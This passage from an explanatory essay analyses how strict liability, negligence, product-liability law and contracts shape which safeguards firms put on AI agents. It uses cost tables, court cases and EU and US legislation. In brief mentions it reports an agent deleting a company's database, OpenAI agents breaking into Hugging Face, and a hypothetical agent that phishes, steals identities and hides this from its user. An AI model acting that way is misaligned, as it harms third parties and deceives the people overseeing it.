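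## Under strict liability, find out how much of the harm the firm will pay for

Under strict liability, courts don't judge the firm's safeguards, so how much the firm spends on them depends on the share of the harm it causes that it will have to pay for.

### When the firm pays for all of it

If the firm in the running example pays for all the harm its agent causes, its own yearly cost equals society's. That cost is lowest, at $990,000, with both safeguards, so the firm buys both.

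The firm can also act on information that only it has. Suppose its records show that review saves 70% of the harm from each error, not 40%. Review alone would then cost $750,000 in total, compared with $870,000 for review and control together. A court that still believed the 40% figure would require control as well, wasting $120,000 a year. Under strict liability, the firm would drop control. It would also consider precautions that courts rarely examine, such as filter thresholds. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, describes the result as an incentive to take the best precautions rather than merely reasonable ones.

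Strict liability also removes the bias toward automation that liability for lapses creates. The firm pays for an error whether a tired approver or an automatic block missed it, so it has no reason to spend more on a block that is no safer than the approver.

The firm also limits its activity because it pays for the harm that gets past its safeguards. It gives agents only the tasks worth more than their full $0.99 cost to society. It gains nothing by keeping its volume just below the level at which a court would start to require control. At the earlier threshold of 625,000 actions a year, a flat $600,000 control saves exactly $600,000 in damages, so the firm's costs do not jump.

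All this depends on the firm's estimate of its own risk. If it believes its agent makes 25 errors a year when the agent makes 50, it will count only half the harm and choose the same safeguards as a firm that expects to pay for half.

### When the firm pays for only part of it

Few firms pay for everything. Some victims never learn whose agent harmed them, some do not sue, and some sue but cannot prove what caused the loss. Let *s* be the share of harm that the firm expects to pay for. Its yearly cost in dollars is then:

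| Safeguards | Firm's yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2,000,000*s* |
| Review alone | 150,000 + 1,200,000*s* |
| Control alone | 600,000 + 400,000*s* |
| Both | 750,000 + 240,000*s* |

If the firm pays for only a very small share of the harm, it does best with no safeguards. Review costs $150,000 and prevents $800,000 of harm, so the firm buys it once its share exceeds 18.75% (150,000/800,000). Control beats having no safeguards only above 37.5%, and at that share review already gives the firm a lower total cost.

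Replacing review with control costs another $450,000 and prevents another $800,000 of harm. The firm makes that change when *s*, the share of the harm it pays for, exceeds 56.25% (450,000 / 800,000). It drops review because control leaves so few errors to review. Adding review back would cost $150,000 and prevent $160,000 of harm, so the firm uses both only when *s* exceeds 93.75%.

| Share of harm paid | The firm buys | Yearly cost to society |
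|---|---|---|
| Below 18.75% | Nothing | $2,000,000 |
| 18.75% to 56.25% | Review alone | $1,350,000 |
| 56.25% to 93.75% | Control alone | $1,000,000 |
| Above 93.75% | Both | $990,000 |

Review comes first only because it prevents more harm per dollar, about $5.30 against $2.70 for control. A firm that pays for a quarter of the harm will buy a safeguard only if it prevents at least $4 of harm for each dollar it costs. If an automatic block with the same catch rate cost $100,000 a year, the firm would want it at any share above 6.25%, and would not want review unless the share exceeded 93.75%. Weakly enforced strict liability therefore pushes firms toward whichever safeguard prevents the most harm per dollar.

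A firm can estimate the share by multiplying the chances of each step from harm to payment. Suppose 80% of victims find out whose agent harmed them, 70% of those bring a claim and 90% of claimants recover in full. The firm then pays for about 50% of the harm and buys only review. If 80% of informed victims brought a claim, the share would rise to almost 58%, the firm would switch to control and society would save $350,000 a year. So a modest change in the cost of suing can matter as much as a change in the liability rule. The firm should also add its own legal fees and lost customers to the damages, since these raise the effective share.

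A legislator could correct for victims who don't sue by multiplying the damages. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, note that if victims sue only a fraction of the time, dividing damages by that fraction restores the full incentive. If victims sued half the time, for example, the firm would pay double damages in each successful suit.

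Requiring the cheaper safeguard can raise the total cost to society. A firm that pays for 60% of the harm would choose control alone, for $840,000. If a regulator required review, the firm would choose review alone, for $870,000, over both safeguards, for $894,000. The cost to society would rise from $1,000,000 to $1,350,000.

Firms can escape paying for harm in the same ways under negligence. If courts set due care correctly and charge a negligent firm only for the harm that its missing safeguards would have prevented, the firm pays 240,000*s* less than under strict liability whichever safeguards it has, so all three thresholds stay the same. If courts instead charged a negligent firm for all the harm, the firm would buy both safeguards at any share above 50%, because it would need both to avoid liability.

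The share of the harm that the firm pays for also affects how many tasks it runs. At 30%, the firm buys review, and each task costs it $0.51 but costs society $1.35. At 75%, it buys control, and each task costs it $0.90 but costs society $1.00. That $0.10 gap is smaller than the $0.24 gap under negligence, so strict liability can restrain activity better than negligence even when the firm pays for only part of the harm.

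### Judgment-proof firms

A firm may also avoid paying for part of the harm because it lacks the money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability as if it caused $30,000. Shavell called injurers judgment-proof when the damages exceed their assets and insurance.

This limit affects control and review differently. A second invented firm has agents with a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing a single loss of $400 million. Expected harm is $2 million a year, as in the running example, but the firm has only $50 million. Control again costs $600,000 and prevents four in five accidents. Review again costs $150,000 and reduces the loss by 40%, to $240 million.

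| Safeguards | Yearly chance of a loss | Size of the loss | Expected harm | Firm's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 200 | $400 million | $2,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Review alone | 1 in 200 | $240 million | $1,200,000 | $250,000 |
| Control alone | 1 in 1,000 | $400 million | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Both | 1 in 1,000 | $240 million | $240,000 | $50,000 |

Control would cost the firm $600,000 and save it only $200,000. Review would save it nothing, because the firm loses its $50 million whether the damage is $400 million or $240 million. The firm therefore buys neither. It will also run the agents if they earn it more than $250,000 a year, although they cost society at least $990,000 a year.

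Dari Mattiacci and de Geest explain the difference by separating precautions that make an accident less likely from precautions that make it smaller. A ship's navigation equipment does the first and its lifeboats do the second. An owner who could not pay for a wreck anyway has no financial reason to carry lifeboats. For a precaution that only makes the accident smaller, they show that the owner buys it only if its assets *t* are large enough:

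*t* ≥ *h* + *x*/*p*,

where *h* is the loss that remains with the precaution, *x* is its cost and *p* is the probability of an accident. For review in the second example, that is $240 million plus $150,000 × 200, or $270 million.

By then the firm would prefer control, which lowers its yearly chance of losing everything by 0.4 percentage points. That reduction is worth $600,000 to a firm with $150 million. Once control has cut accidents to a fifth, review pays for itself only if the firm has at least $390 million. A firm in this position therefore never buys review alone. It buys nothing below $150 million, control alone between $150 million and $390 million, and both above that.

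Paying for only a small share of the harm has opposite effects on a firm depending on why the share is small. A wealthy firm that victims sue a quarter of the time will buy review. A firm that has only $100 million to cover a $400 million loss will buy neither review nor control, and if it grows, it will buy control first. Multiplying the damages would help with the first firm but not the second, which already can't pay the full loss.

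Some controls reduce the magnitude of a loss rather than its probability. A judgment-proof firm gains from a daily spending limit, for example, only if the limit brings the loss below what the firm owns. Reviews can also reduce probability, as when a review of near misses leads to a fix that makes the next accident less likely. Such a review has some value even to a judgment-proof firm.

Insolvency can occasionally lead to too much precaution. The owner who saves money on lifeboats would pay more after a wreck and so may spend too much on navigation, but only if its assets exceed the loss that would remain with lifeboats on board. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, add that precautions are cheaper for an insolvent firm because victims cannot claim the money already spent on them. For the firm with $50 million, this lowers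 the cost of control by about $600 a year.

Shavell found the problem milder under negligence, because a firm that takes due care isn't liable. If courts required both safeguards in the second example and held a firm without them liable for the whole loss, a firm with more than $150 million would buy both. Legislators can also require firms to carry liability insurance, which improves care if insurers can observe it, according to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005).

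### Manufacturing defects and design defects

A seller of agents is most likely to face strict liability in the form of product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product. Lawfare traces the American version to the mid-20th century, when Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that mass production had put manufacturing processes beyond the public's understanding. The manufacturer could be liable even if it had been careful.

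A victim still has to show a defect, and American courts treat two kinds of defect differently. A manufacturing defect occurs when a product departs from its own design, such as when one bottle out of thousands has a crack. The manufacturer pays for the resulting harm no matter how good its quality control was. A design defect is present in every unit. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the Third Restatement, a 1998 guide for judges from the American Law Institute, tests designs by weighing risk against utility, which is closer to negligence.

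Copies of a program are normally identical, so most complaints about software seem to concern its design. A victim who says that an agent should have asked for confirmation before deleting a database would be alleging a design defect, and the court would apply a test much like the Hand formula. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. If courts agreed, a developer would pay for harm from inadequate data however careful it had been, but for harm from a missing confirmation step only if the step would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent.

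American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product at all. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) describes one court that treated an app as a product because a company had mass-marketed it for profit. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot, the court allowed claims about design features such as weak age verification but dismissed claims about what the chatbot wrote. Under that approach, a missing spending limit looks like a design feature that a victim could sue over, while a false statement in an agent's email looks more like content. A developer would then expect to pay for a larger share of the harm from bad payments than from bad messages, and would put its controls on payments.

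### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date forward by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a product that is substantially modified, including through an AI system's continued learning, counts as new.

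Under the directive text that the Council of the EU published, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that it took care, but a court still has to judge how safe the product should have been. Courts therefore still have to examine safeguards, which pure strict liability would not require.

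Several details favor automatic blocks over warnings and approval prompts. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers must also foresee the mistakes that users of machinery make when they lose concentration. A developer that relies on a person to catch an agent's dangerous commands could therefore struggle to blame that person for approving one. A manufacturer that designs a product to be able to develop unexpected behavior also remains liable if that behavior causes harm.

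The rules on control after sale also give developers a reason to review. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defense fails if the cause is software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can usually update it for as long as it offers the agent. It then pays for defects that emerge in use, so finding and fixing them early saves it money. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, which removes one reason to delay a fix.

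Other provisions raise the share of harm that manufacturers pay for. Courts must presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Victims can also demand relevant evidence from the manufacturer. Contracts and national laws cannot cap what the manufacturer owes the victim. The €500 deductible for property damage also disappears (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). However, a manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defense.

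For most business agents, the list of covered damage matters more than the points above. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but companies cannot. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover money that an agent wastes or sends to the wrong account, unless the loss results from covered damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about firms that sell agents under their own brand, and contrasts it with JPMorgan's decision to leave clients with the losses their AI agents cause.

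PocketOS would have had no claim under the directive, because it is a company and the deleted records were business data. If all the harm in the running example were of that kind, the directive would add nothing to the share the firm pays, and any pressure on the firm would have to come from contracts or national negligence law. A developer whose agents serve both households and businesses should calculate the share separately for each. The directive may justify blocking actions that could damage a family's photographs but not actions that could delete a company's invoices.

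The share of the harm a firm pays for also depends on when each country writes the directive into national law. A directive generally binds companies only through that law, and Januschewsky reported on 4 December 2026 that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Consultation on a draft had closed on 12 November. If a country is late, victims may have to rely on its older law until it passes the new one.

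### Whether every guardrail failure is a defect

A guardrail is a control that a developer builds into an AI system to stop harmful outputs or actions. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues that American product liability could penalize developers for adding guardrails. He is the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. His argument appeared in July 2026 in *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the ALI Adviser's collection of writing connected with that project.

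The argument starts from the Third Restatement's definition of a manufacturing defect as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. Geistfeld says the Restatement treats malfunctions the same way. This causes little trouble for a physical safety device. A carmaker intends an airbag to inflate in response to certain physical triggers. If the airbag follows that specification and a passenger is still hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned.

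Developers, however, typically specify AI guardrails by the result they want, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any harm the guardrail was supposed to prevent then departs from the developer's intent and counts as a malfunction, even if no guardrail could have prevented it. The developer is strictly liable for each malfunction. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

In the running example, a firm that already has review needs to be 62.5% sure of being held liable under negligence for omitting control before it adds control. If every guardrail failure counts as a defect, adding control also makes the firm pay for the $240,000 of harm that still gets through. This raises the total cost of control to $840,000 and the required certainty to 87.5%. Logs would not add this liability, because a log that accurately records an error has worked as its designer intended. Treating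 every guardrail failure as a defect would therefore push developers from control toward review.

The tax arises because courts would apply strict liability when a guardrail fails and something like negligence when one is missing. If the firm had to pay for all harm in both cases, it would add control. The tax matters little for a cheap and well-known block, because a developer that left it out could be almost certain of losing in court.

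The doctrine's wording makes the tax plausible, but developers might avoid it by describing their guardrails differently. Anthropic, for example, has published miss rates for its check on coding agents. If a developer described a guardrail as a filter that catches most dangerous commands, it would be hard to call a single miss a departure from what the developer intended. Courts can also depart from a Restatement, which is only guidance for judges.

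Geistfeld proposes returning to what he takes to be the original meaning of the 1965 rule on strict product liability. A court would ask whether the guardrail performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have read an adequate warning do not expect the guardrail to remove every risk, so an isolated failure would not be a defect. This test works better for customers than for strangers, because a stranger whose account is emptied by someone else's agent has never seen the warning.

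European courts could face a version of the same problem. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the directive makes failure to fulfil that purpose a factor in deciding whether the product is defective. A company that sells a guardrail as a separate product is more exposed to this provision than a developer that builds one into its agent. But the failure is only one of several factors, so a court could still find that a good guardrail is not defective even though it misses some things.

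### The dispute over strict liability for AI

Supporters of strict liability for AI are mainly concerned with harm to third parties. Weil points out that customers who suffer from a bad system can switch to a competitor, but third parties don't have that leverage. Weil also expects courts in negligence cases to ask only whether a company followed established safety practices.

In one of Weil's examples, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and hides this from the user. To prove negligence, the victims would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may not be one. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make the developer liable for conduct that would be wrongful in a human, if neither the user nor any firm that had adapted the model intended or could have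 foreseen it. The bill would raise the share of such harm that the developer pays for from close to zero.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would go further and legally classify advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, one so dangerous that whoever carries it out pays for the harm it causes, however careful they are. Porcaro wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible. Porcaro argues that advanced AI poses some risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove. Under negligence, a careful firm does not pay for harm that results from this remaining risk.

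The break-in also led Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy to introduce a bill that would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley summarized the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it," according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability directive in 2025. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI liability rules back, while a leading center-right member considers the EU's AI Act sufficient.

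Opponents reply that AI is too varied for a single rule. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson, 2026) contrasts an AI-enabled treadmill with an AI demolition robot and recommends specific legislation for activities that could be catastrophic. It also argues that no theory of tort law justifies treating harm from AI differently from the same harm by other means. Herbosch thinks AI agents largely resemble ordinary products and need only targeted changes to existing law. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, for example, where it can be unclear whether a treatment affected a patient's recovery.

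Much of the disagreement concerns proof. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* describes a common view that companies should be strictly liable because AI is too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect, and argues that the usual theory is biased toward that conclusion. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior said that courts do not always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. In the same article, the law professor Ryan Calo said that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful. He added that liability for negligence can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

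If Lior and Calo are right about proof, the choice of rule matters less for safeguards than either side suggests, since both rules can produce the same thresholds. It still matters for precautions courts do not see and for the number of tasks firms give to agents. With $0.24 of remaining harm per task, as in the running example, strict liability would discourage only tasks that are barely worthwhile. It would discourage many more where the remaining risk is large compared with what a task is worth, the situation Porcaro has in mind.

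Strict liability can also discourage worthwhile activity when the firm receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a task is worth $1.20 to society but the firm can charge only $0.90 for it. A firm that bears the full cost of $0.99 will turn the task down, although society would gain $0.21. Herbosch considers such benefits to others one of the few ways AI differs from ordinary products. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer that gives its model away collects almost none of the benefit, so making it pay for all the harm could stop it from releasing models that do more good than harm.

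## Settling which firm pays, and whether supervising an agent makes a firm liable

The firm in the running example causes the harm, pays for it and chooses every safeguard. Real incidents usually involve several firms, each controlling different safeguards. In the PocketOS incident, Anthropic could have trained its model to be more cautious, Cursor could have blocked destructive commands, Railway could have delayed the deletion, and PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. In general, developers can make an agent more accurate and build in automatic blocks, while deployers decide what it is allowed to access and whether anyone supervises it.

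A liability rule leads to a safeguard only if the firm it holds liable can install or buy that safeguard. Suppose in the running example only the developer can build the $600,000 control, and only the deployer can do the $150,000 review. If the developer pays for all the harm, it builds the control, the deployer skips the review, and society bears $1,000,000. If the deployer pays instead, it does the review and society bears $1,350,000. The deployer would also gain $960,000 from the control, so it could pay the developer to build one, but it would want a way to tell whether the control worked.

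American law has not settled who pays. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents exist and that the developer and the user both shape what a model does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Relying on existing law would leave the question largely to the courts.

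### A model of a developer and an expert who can check its AI

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models the choice between making developers pay and making users pay. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe activity worth nothing to her and a risky one worth *V*. With probability *q*, the risky activity harms someone else by *H*, which is more than *V*. If it does, the expert loses *d*, which covers damage to her reputation and her concern for the victim.

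Before choosing, the expert can buy an AI system's recommendation. The recommendation is right with probability *p*, the system's accuracy. Otherwise the system has hallucinated, and the recommendation is no better than a coin toss. Checking costs the expert *k* and exposes a hallucination with probability *m*. Everyone knows *p*₀, the baseline accuracy of current technology. The developer can spend money to raise accuracy above *p*₀, but the expert cannot see whether it has.

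The developer cannot charge more for making the investment, because the expert cannot see it. The developer therefore invests nothing if the expert pays for harm. Making the developer pay leads it to invest, but gives the expert less reason to check.

In most of the analysis, the activity is dangerous enough that the expert would avoid it without the AI. If *D* is the damages she would have to pay, and checking is worthwhile at all, she checks a favorable recommendation only while accuracy is below

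*A* / [*A* + 2(1 − *q*)*k*], where *A* = *m*[*q*(*D* + *d*) − *V*] − *k*.

De Chiara and colleagues draw one of their graphs with *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2. With these numbers, an expert who has to pay for harm will check as long as accuracy is below 89%, while one who does not have to pay never checks, because concern for her reputation alone does not justify the effort.

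Their first proposition shows that when experts care more about their reputations, developer liability can distort checking in either direction. If *d* is 20 instead of 4, an expert who pays for harm checks when the AI's accuracy is between 25% and 96%. If the developer pays, she checks when it is between 10% and 83%. She therefore checks too little between 83% and 96%, and between 10% and 25% she uses the AI and checks it when she should have avoided the activity. When checking is less effective for its cost, developer liability can also make her too cautious. She knows that she will not check, so she avoids using the AI to protect her reputation.

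Under the second proposition, making the expert pay can be better overall only if it leads her to check and checking is worth its cost. Once baseline accuracy is high enough, making the developer pay is always better. The next table uses the numbers from the graph. Total value is the benefit of the activity minus the costs of harm, checking and investment.

| Baseline accuracy | If the expert pays | If the developer pays |
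|---|---|---|
| 50% | Accuracy stays at 50%, with checking; total value 1.12 | Accuracy rises to 63%, without checking; total value 0.99 |
| 70% | Accuracy stays at 70%, with checking; total value 1.74 | Accuracy rises to 80%, without checking; total value 1.78 |

The better rule changes at a baseline of about 65%, because the developer's investment becomes worth more than the expert's checks. An expert who had to pay for harm would still check at that point.

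According to the third proposition, apparent improvements can make the system less accurate. If the expert gets better at catching hallucinations, fewer of them cause harm, so a developer that pays for harm has less reason to prevent them. With these numbers, an expert who checks reduces the developer's gain from extra accuracy by four fifths. Greater concern for reputation can also lower accuracy, because the expert may refuse to rely on a system that the developer has too little incentive to perfect.

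Better baseline technology can also end checking while it is still worthwhile. When the developer pays, the expert with *d* = 20 stops checking at 83% accuracy. If outside research lifts accuracy just past that point, her own risk no longer justifies a check, and she ignores the victim's risk, which still does. The developer would rather she kept checking, since it pays for the errors she misses, and it may have to spend more on accuracy than the improvement is worth.

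The fourth proposition considers a compromise in which the expert pays unless she checked, in which case the developer pays. This option weakens the case for making the expert pay whether or not she checked, which can then be better only if checking is worthwhile, baseline accuracy is in the middle range, the expert cares little about reputation, and a court cannot verify what her check found. The compromise also causes too much checking, because the expert can avoid paying by checking.

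Most of these results depend on the developer's investment being invisible. If everyone could see the system's true accuracy, the expert would pay more for a better system, and making her liable would lead to the best investment and the best checking. Publishing reliable error rates could therefore achieve some of what developer liability achieves. Another result favors developer liability for activities safe enough to be worthwhile even without the AI, because the expert makes the same choices under both rules and only the developer's investment changes.

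### From checking a recommendation to supervising an agent

The expert in the model can read a recommendation and think before she acts, but an agent allows no such pause unless someone has built one in. PocketOS, for example, could not have stopped the deletion by watching more closely. The developer's design therefore helps determine both how much a check costs and how much it catches. Deployer liability cannot produce live supervision if the product doesn't support it, though it may lead deployers to choose products that do.

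The number of actions also matters more. In the running example, each action carries $2 of expected harm. An approver who catches 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, prevents about 27 cents of expected harm per action, enough to pay for 16 seconds of review at $60 an hour. If the developer halves the error rate, that falls to 8 seconds. If the deployer expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, it will fund no more than 4 seconds even at the original error rate. But if all 50 errors were among the 8,000 actions that appear irreversible, the same approver would prevent $34 of expected harm for each of those actions, enough to pay for more than half an hour of review on each.

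The compromise in the fourth proposition works less well for agents. A doctor has to do some work to check a diagnosis, but someone supervising an agent may be able to click "approve" without reading anything, and that click could then transfer liability to the developer. A court would need evidence that the approver had enough time and information to make a decision.

The model also has only one expert, but a developer that sells the same agent to a hundred firms can protect all of them with one improvement, which strengthens the case for making the developer pay. De Chiara and colleagues allow the damages to be shared, which preserves part of each firm's incentive to prevent harm. The deployer's share would have to be large enough to make supervision worth the expense for the riskiest actions, where a few minutes of attention prevent the most harm.

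### Vicarious liability and assumed duties

Some firms might avoid supervising an AI agent for fear that supervision would make them liable. The fear has some basis in vicarious liability, under which one party pays for a wrong that another party committed. A restaurant pays if its employee carelessly hits a pedestrian while delivering a meal, but a customer who hires an independent courier normally does not pay for the courier's accidents. American courts distinguish employees from contractors mainly by asking whether the hiring party had the right to control how the work was done. An employer with that right does not avoid liability by choosing not to supervise.

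The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, also depends on control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which defines an agent as one who acts on someone's behalf and "subject to the principal's control." The Restatement does not count a computer program as an agent, and one of its comments treats programs as the instruments of the people who use them. A court that followed this comment would ask whether the deployer had used the program carelessly.

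Anat Lior proposed in a 2020 article that courts treat AI like an employee. A deployer would then pay for its agent's wrongs however closely it supervised the agent, so supervision would reduce the damages it owed by preventing harm, without itself making the deployer liable. But Kolt warns that the usual ways of managing human agents, such as monitoring and incentives, may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed.

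The control test matters more for relations between firms. A developer that tells customers how to run their agents might worry about becoming liable for the customers' mistakes. Franchise law suggests that setting standards is usually safe. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), California's Supreme Court held that a franchisor does not become vicariously liable for a franchisee's employees just by imposing a uniform system. It must also have a general right to control matters such as hiring, supervision and discipline. By analogy, a developer could require spending limits without much risk, but would be more exposed if it ran a customer's agents from day to day.

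A firm can also take on a duty by volunteering. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse went dark. The Supreme Court said the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working. The Restatement (Second) of Torts has a similar rule for anyone who undertakes a service that protects third parties. A careless provider is liable for physical harm if its carelessness increased the risk, if it took over a duty that someone else owed to the victims, or if someone relied on the service.

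A developer that advertises round-the-clock monitoring of customers' agents therefore risks liability if nobody is doing the monitoring, especially if customers have cut back on their own supervision because of the offer. The risk is much lower if the developer monitors carefully or makes clear that customers must not depend on its monitoring. The rule thus discourages unreliable supervision more than supervision in general. It also covers only physical harm, including property damage, which excludes most mistaken payments, though victims of those may have other claims.

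### CompuServe, Prodigy and the reward for keeping one's distance

Two cases about early online services show how a control test can reward a firm for supervising less. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York considered an allegedly defamatory newsletter in a CompuServe forum managed by an outside company. CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before it appeared. The court ruled for CompuServe, treating it like a newsstand, which is liable only if it knows or has reason to know of the defamation. CompuServe had a contractual right to remove material that broke its standards, but the court did not consider that enough control to make it responsible for the outside company.

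Prodigy marketed itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive language, and board leaders who could delete messages. In 1994 an anonymous user accused the securities firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on one of its boards. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court decided that Prodigy's editorial control made it a publisher, with greater liability than CompuServe. Prodigy received about 60,000 messages a day, too many to read before they were posted, so its partial supervision exposed it to liability for messages that nobody at the company had seen.

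The running example shows how strong this disincentive could be. Suppose a firm that supervises its agents pays for all the remaining harm, while a firm with no safeguards pays for only a share of the harm. The next table gives the share above which each safeguard is better for the firm than doing nothing. It adds an approver who costs $50,000 a year and catches 13.6% of errors.

| Safeguard | Harm that remains | Share needed if supervision does not affect liability | Share needed if supervision makes the firm pay for all remaining harm |
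|---|---|---|---|
| Control | $400,000 | 37.5% | 50% |
| Review | $1,200,000 | 18.75% | 67.5% |
| Human approver | $1,728,000 | 18.4% | 88.9% |

A control test discourages approval the most, because a firm that approves its agents' actions takes responsibility for all their errors while catching few of them. It discourages effective blocking much less. The test could therefore lead firms to give up cheap, partial supervision that is worth having.

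The court in *Stratton Oakmont* doubted that services would abandon moderation, because customers might pay for a more controlled service and so compensate Prodigy for the added liability. This reasoning applies better to customers who want protection from an agent than to strangers the agent might harm, since strangers pay the firm nothing.

Congress removed the disincentive in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally stops courts from treating online services as the publishers of other people's content and protects services that remove content in good faith. The law came within a year of the decision, leaving little time to see whether services would moderate less. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court also declined to treat Prodigy as the publisher of a message just because it screened other messages.

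Section 230 may not protect firms that run AI agents from liability. De Chiara and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the law covers hallucinations, because the AI generates them itself, although it learned from other people's material. An agent's payments and deletions look even less like someone else's content.

A deployer also has less to gain from staying uninvolved than CompuServe did. It chose the agent, gave it access and benefits from its work, so failing to supervise it may itself be negligent. Staying uninvolved is more attractive to firms one step removed, such as a developer whose customers run its model on their own computers, or a company that hires a contractor and never asks whether the contractor uses agents.

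### Rules that apply whoever was in control

A non-delegable duty removes much of the legal benefit a firm gets from keeping its distance from an agent. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly, and she hit another car. She had not been careless, but California's Supreme Court held her responsible for the mechanic's negligence because she could not pass on her legal duty to keep the brakes in order. If courts applied the same principle to agents, a company that sent its invoices to a contractor would pay for errors the contractor's agent made because someone was negligent. The company would therefore have a reason to ask what safeguards the contractor used. The rule applies only when there was negligence, so it would not cover an error that got past reasonable safeguards.

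Legislators can go further by making liability independent of control. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model state bill that would make frontier developers, the builders of the most advanced models, strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. A developer could not avoid liability by declining to supervise, so supervision could only reduce the damages it paid. The rule on software updates in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive has a similar effect.

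A narrower California law, Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had suggested that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements.

AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable. The victim still has to establish negligence, a defect or some other basis for the claim. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. A deployer cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the developer should have added a confirmation step. The developer can reply that the deployer gave the agent too much access.

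The law therefore removes a reward for giving agents more autonomy but does not set how developers and deployers divide liability. Under California's other rules, each defendant jointly at fault can generally be required to pay the victim's full economic losses, but only its own share of noneconomic losses such as pain and suffering. If an agent empties a stranger's account and the developer cannot pay a judgment, a deployer with a small share of the fault may have to cover the whole loss.

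### Indemnities and disclaimers

Firms can also move the cost between themselves by contract. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability, and a disclaimer or cap limits what one party can recover from the other. These terms don't normally stop an outside victim from suing. A deployer that pays a victim under a court judgment may then collect from the developer if the contract allows it and the developer has the money.

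Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI assistants. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit a developer to invest in avoiding infringement, because the developer takes on a cost that it would otherwise leave to its customers. Microsoft's promise applies only if customers use the content filters and guardrails built into the product, which gives them a reason to leave those controls on even though Microsoft pays the damages.

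Contracts can also protect the developer. In a second model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says frontier developers routinely disclaim liability in business contracts and shift it downstream. The group is arguing for a law against the practice, so the claim needs checking against a firm's own contracts. Shifting liability does little harm if the deployer can judge the agent's accuracy and pay more for a better one. If the deployer can't, the developer loses its reason to invest, as in the model.

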